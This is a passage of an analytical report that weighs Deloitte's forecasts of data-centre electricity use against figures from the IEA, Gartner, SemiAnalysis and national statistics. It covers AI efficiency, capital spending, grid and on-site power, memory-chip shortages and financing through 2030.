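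Deloitte's forecast for the United States, taken from the IEA's *Electricity 2024*, was that data centres would use 260 TWh in 2026, or 6% of the country's electricity. This looks more accurate than its world total but may be too low. Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. In their main scenario, use grows by 22% in 2025, to about 234 TWh, and by 29% in 2026, to about 302 TWh. The IEA estimates that total American electricity use grew by 2.1% in 2025 and expects growth of close to 2% a year afterwards. At those rates, 302 TWh would be about 7% of the total in 2026.

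Smith and colleagues' estimate may be somewhat high, because it counts all of the technology companies' own AI chips as American. Storrow (2026), in *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*, reports that the IDCA's latest figure is 256 TWh, or 6%, which almost matches Deloitte's figure. These shares are not comparable with the EIA's official estimate that servers used 7% of commercial-sector electricity in 2025, because that estimate leaves out cooling and is a share of the commercial sector's electricity rather than the whole country's.

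If the American figure is about right or too low, the excess in Deloitte's world total must come from other countries. Deloitte repeated a forecast that data centres would use 6% of China's electricity in 2026, or nearly 600 TWh, which is far above other researchers' estimates. Kamiya and Coroamă estimate that Chinese data centres used 70 to 130 TWh in 2023, and the IDCA's latest figure is 74 TWh.

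Ireland allows a better test because its statistics office, the CSO, compiles data-centre use from electricity meters. Deloitte wrote in 2024 that data centres consumed a fifth of the country's electricity, and it expected that share to rise. The CSO's figures support both claims, with shares of 21% for 2023, 22% for 2024 and 23% for 2025. Irish data centres used 7.66 TWh in 2025, 10% more than in 2024, while use by all other customers grew by 2%.

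Even the Irish total involves some judgement, because the meter records do not label data centres. The CSO identifies them by searching for operators' names, reading industry reports and checking what the largest electricity customers do. Ireland accounts for only about 1.6% of the IEA's world estimate for 2025, so the Irish total cannot show whether Deloitte, the IEA or Gartner is closest on the global total.

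## What will decide whether use doubles by 2030

Data-centre electricity use has to grow by 17% a year to get from the 485 TWh that the IEA estimates for 2025 to the 1,065 TWh that Deloitte forecast for 2030. The IEA estimates that it grew at that rate in 2025. Deloitte's forecast required growth of only 14.7% a year because it started from 536 TWh. Doubling the IEA's figure to 970 TWh would require 14.9% a year.

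To grow by a steady percentage, data-centre electricity use must rise by a larger amount each year. It rose by about 70 TWh in 2025. At 17% a year, it would rise by about 82 TWh in 2026 and 155 TWh in 2030. If it kept rising by 70 TWh a year, it would reach only 835 TWh by 2030. Whether use can grow by 17% a year depends on how quickly AI becomes more efficient, how much electricity use each dollar of investment adds, and whether suppliers can deliver enough chips and power.

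### Efficiency and the growth of AI use

In its 2024 chapter, Deloitte gave an example of how much electricity AI answers would add to web search. If AI answered 5% of the world's daily searches, it would need about 20,000 servers, each with eight GPUs and an average draw of 6.5 kilowatts. Together they would draw 130 megawatts and use 3.12 gigawatt-hours a day, or 1.14 TWh a year. At the same rate, answering every search would take 400,000 servers and about 23 TWh a year.

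In 2026 the IEA estimated that the same switch, with simple text queries replacing all conventional searches, would use less than 4 TWh. The two calculations may assume different numbers of searches or lengths of answer, but much of the gap is probably due to improved efficiency. Deloitte relied on a 2023 paper, and the IEA finds that the energy needed for an AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Search matters little to the forecast in any case, because even the higher estimate of 23 TWh would be only about 4% of the growth Deloitte expected between 2025 and 2030.

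So far, AI use has grown faster than efficiency. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, so if each task took a tenth of the energy, they could have done about 15 times as much work. The big model providers reported only three times as many active users. The comparison is rough because the same sites also train models, but it suggests people are giving AI more and harder work. The IEA says making video, reasoning through a problem or acting as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. If one search in a hundred became a task needing 1,000 times the energy, those tasks alone could use up to 40 TWh a year, ten times as much as answering every search with simple text.

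Deloitte made a similar argument in a chapter of *TMT Predictions 2026*, released in November 2025. It predicted that inference, which means running finished models, would take two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, up from a third in 2023. Deloitte concluded that the world would still probably need all the data centres then planned, and all their electricity, although some analysts expected the shift to reduce the need for large data centres because a single answer takes far less computing than training a model. Deloitte cited estimates that refining a model after its first training takes 30 times the computing of that training, and that "long thinking", in which a model reasons before it answers, takes over 100 times as much as a simple reply.

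In 2024 Deloitte recommended moving some AI work to phones and personal computers. But in the chapter, a year later, it thought that these devices' chips could handle only simple requests and that almost all AI computing in 2026 would take place in large data centres or on companies' own AI servers.

Some of the chapter's evidence is weak. The multiples of 30 and 100 come from Nvidia, which sells the chips. Deloitte also wrote that demand for computing would grow four- to fivefold a year until 2030, but its source is an article about training the most advanced models. Deloitte thought growth in that part of AI computing had slowed. The rate is also hard to reconcile with the electricity forecasts. The IEA projects that electricity use by AI-focused sites will grow by about 25% a year. To quadruple their computing each year with that electricity, the sites would need their equipment to become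 more than three times as efficient every year. The chips that Deloitte described in 2024 were that much more efficient than the previous generation, but operators would need a similar improvement every year and would have to replace all their old chips each time.

Mytton gives reasons to expect both higher and lower use. AI companies can't repeat the move out of company server rooms that saved so much electricity in the 2010s, because they already use hyperscale sites. Agents also create work for ordinary processors, memory and storage, so a forecast that counts only GPUs will miss part of their electricity use. Gartner forecasts that conventional servers' electricity use will rise by less than 4% between 2025 and 2027, which looks too low if Mytton is right about agents. But he distrusts the most extreme forecasts, since companies have a strong financial reason to save electricity and eventually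 do. The 2025 figures are more consistent with use growing faster than efficiency improves, but they cover only one year.

### Why spending rose faster than electricity use

Deloitte expected a group of major hyperscalers to spend more than $220 billion on capital projects in 2025. In an endnote, it gave a figure of at least $250 billion for a wider group that included other data-centre operators. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion, according to the IEA. Spending was therefore 60% to 80% above Deloitte's figures, while electricity use was about 10% below its forecast.

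Even a very large surprise in spending has a modest effect on electricity use at first, because AI data centres are expensive and most of the electricity in any year goes to equipment that companies bought earlier. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) puts the most advanced sites at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including the computing equipment. At that price, the $180 billion of spending above Deloitte's lower figure would buy 3.6 to 4.5 GW. Running at full power all year, that capacity would use 32 to 39 TWh, less than the 51 TWh by which Deloitte's figure for 2025 exceeds the IEA's.

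Several other things could have widened the gap, and the evidence for them varies:

- **Different companies.** Deloitte's own endnote documents this one, but its wider group still leaves $150 billion unexplained.
- **Costlier chips.** The price rises are well documented. The IEA found that memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and Deloitte expected chips to take over half of spending on AI data centres in 2026. How much of the extra spending in 2025 went on higher prices is a matter of inference.
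- **Partly filled sites.** The IEA reports that operators install servers gradually and often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first. It does not say how much this lowered use in 2025.
- **Construction delays.** Companies pay for land, buildings and equipment before they switch servers on, so some of the money spent in 2025 must have gone into unfinished sites. The amount is unknown, and the IEA's satellite tracking points to fast building. The capacity of the newest AI sites more than tripled in 18 months.

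The IEA expects leading hyperscalers and newer AI cloud companies to spend $715 billion in 2026. From 2026 to 2030, it expects the world to invest $3.9 trillion in data centres and their annual electricity use to rise by 465 TWh. Reaching Deloitte's total would require a rise of 580 TWh. At the same ratio of investment to added electricity use, that would cost about $4.9 trillion, or nearly $1 trillion a year, though the cost would rise or fall with chip prices. Deloitte thought it realistic for annual spending on AI data centres to reach roughly $1 trillion by 2028, so its views on investment and electricity are at least compatible.

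### Grid connections and on-site power

Spending on data centres raises their electricity use only if the sites can get power. The IEA says a new grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, and gas turbines take about five.

The queues for grid connections include many projects that companies will never build. In Texas, the queue of large new loads grew from 63 GW in December 2024, about three-quarters of it data centres, to more than 230 GW in January 2026. The state's highest recorded demand is 85 GW.

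Analysts at SemiAnalysis are far more optimistic than the IEA about how quickly the industry can get around grid constraints. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) forecast that additions of American data-centre capacity will rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030. Running at half power, 84 GW of capacity would use about 370 TWh a year, more than a third of Deloitte's figure for the world.

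They agree that the grid can't supply this. By their count, American power companies add only about 15 GW a year of capacity that the grid can rely on at peak demand, and spare capacity runs out by 2027. They describe utilities that promise a site 500 MW in 2027 and later move the date to 2029. Their answer is on-site generation, which they expect to power well over half of new American data centres from 2028. Developers who can't get large turbines are buying fuel cells and gas engines. Some AI companies have also relaxed their demands for reliability, which makes on-site power cheaper. Many of Meta's own AI data centres have no backup generators and aim to run 99% of the time, which allows more than three days of downtime a year.

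The IEA expects on-site gas plants to provide 15 to 27 GW for data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect much more, with the yearly market for on-site equipment alone passing 50 GW by 2029. In the IEA's analysis, a site that relies on its own gas plant has to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it needs, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. The IEA's satellite images showed that developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the American projects.

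The satellite evidence favours the IEA for the next year or two, since a power plant that nobody has started building will not supply a data centre in 2027. It is a weaker guide to 2029 or 2030, because fuel cells and engines are quick to install. SemiAnalysis tracks individual sites and power plants in great detail, but it sells the models behind its forecast, so outsiders can't easily check them.

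### Memory chips

AI chips need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. The leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023, and the IEA expects them to have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte also takes three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Stocks of memory chips fell from almost four months' supply in late 2024 to about three weeks' a year later. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory makers can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027.

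Forecasts of when the memory shortage will end differ by about three years. Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy, expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*). Memory companies are more pessimistic. Micron expects supply to tighten through 2028 (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*), and customers have already committed to buying most of its 2027 output. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, thinks supply and demand are unlikely to balance before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Both companies gain when worried customers order early, which is a reason for some skepticism about their warnings.

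Deloitte, which doesn't sell memory, expects the longest shortage. GamesBeat's *RAMageddon* reports that the firm expects new factories to add supply only in 2029 or 2030. Deloitte (2026) released *TMT Predictions 2027* on 3 December 2026. The announcement begins with a prediction that the memory shortage will worsen and that relief may be years away. It is unclear whether the new edition changes the electricity forecast. None of the 13 topics Deloitte listed for the 2026 edition was a new electricity total.

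A long memory shortage would not by itself rule out 1,065 TWh. If memory makers supplied enough for 25 GW of AI servers every year from 2026 to 2030, companies would install 125 GW. At half power, those servers would use about 550 TWh a year, not counting cooling, which is close to the 580 TWh of growth that Deloitte's total requires. Some would add less because they would replace older machines or run for only part of 2030, but others would add more because they would run at well above half power.

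### Local opposition and financing

Residents have stopped or slowed some projects because of concerns about electricity prices and the environment. In the United States, opponents blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to figures cited by the IEA. Developers can often move a blocked project elsewhere, so the lasting effect on world electricity use is probably smaller than that sum suggests. Many governments also encourage data centres. At least 37 American states offer them tax incentives, although local anger could put those at risk. China supports the industry, but its president has warned against overinvestment and developers there have cancelled many projects.

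Money could be a more serious limit. Hyperscalers used to pay for data centres mostly from their earnings, but the IEA expected spending in 2026 to use up almost all the cash their businesses generate. AI companies borrowed about $200 billion in 2025 and will need to borrow more. By February 2026, newer AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave had lost nearly all the stock-market value they had gained since March 2025.

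Share prices fell much further in the autumn. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026 (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). Reuters linked the worst day to worries about financing and the returns on AI spending (2026, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*). Companies have already ordered much of the equipment they will install in 2027, so a shortage of money would probably lower electricity use mainly from 2028. This is roughly the outcome in the IEA's Headwinds Case, which puts data-centre use at about 700 TWh in 2030.

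### Before and after 2030

The IEA sees room for faster growth after 2030 mainly because equipment takes so long to build. A memory-chip factory takes about two years to bring online, and a gas turbine ordered in 2026 may not arrive until 2031. Today's investment in factories and grids will therefore add more to electricity use in the early 2030s than to the 2030 total. AI agents and video may also have created much more demand by the early 2030s.

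Gartner expects faster growth, with use rising by 57% between 2025 and 2027, to 702 TWh. Steady growth towards the IEA's 950 TWh in 2030 would mean a rise of 31% over the same two years, to about 635 TWh. The memory shortage doesn't rule out Gartner's figure. Gartner expects AI-optimised servers to use about 80 TWh more in each of those years. Adding 18 GW of servers a year, running at half power, could account for that increase and is well within the 25 GW limit. Operators would also have to find electricity for the servers almost as fast as they arrive. SemiAnalysis expects them to do so, but the IEA doubts it.

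Gartner's forecast becomes harder to meet after 2027. For electricity use to pass 1,200 TWh in 2030, data centres would have to add at least 166 TWh a year, more than twice the increase in 2025. If the supply of memory chips still limited the industry to 25 GW of new AI servers a year, those servers would add about 110 TWh running at half power, not counting cooling. They would have to run well above half power, or other equipment would have to make up much of the difference.
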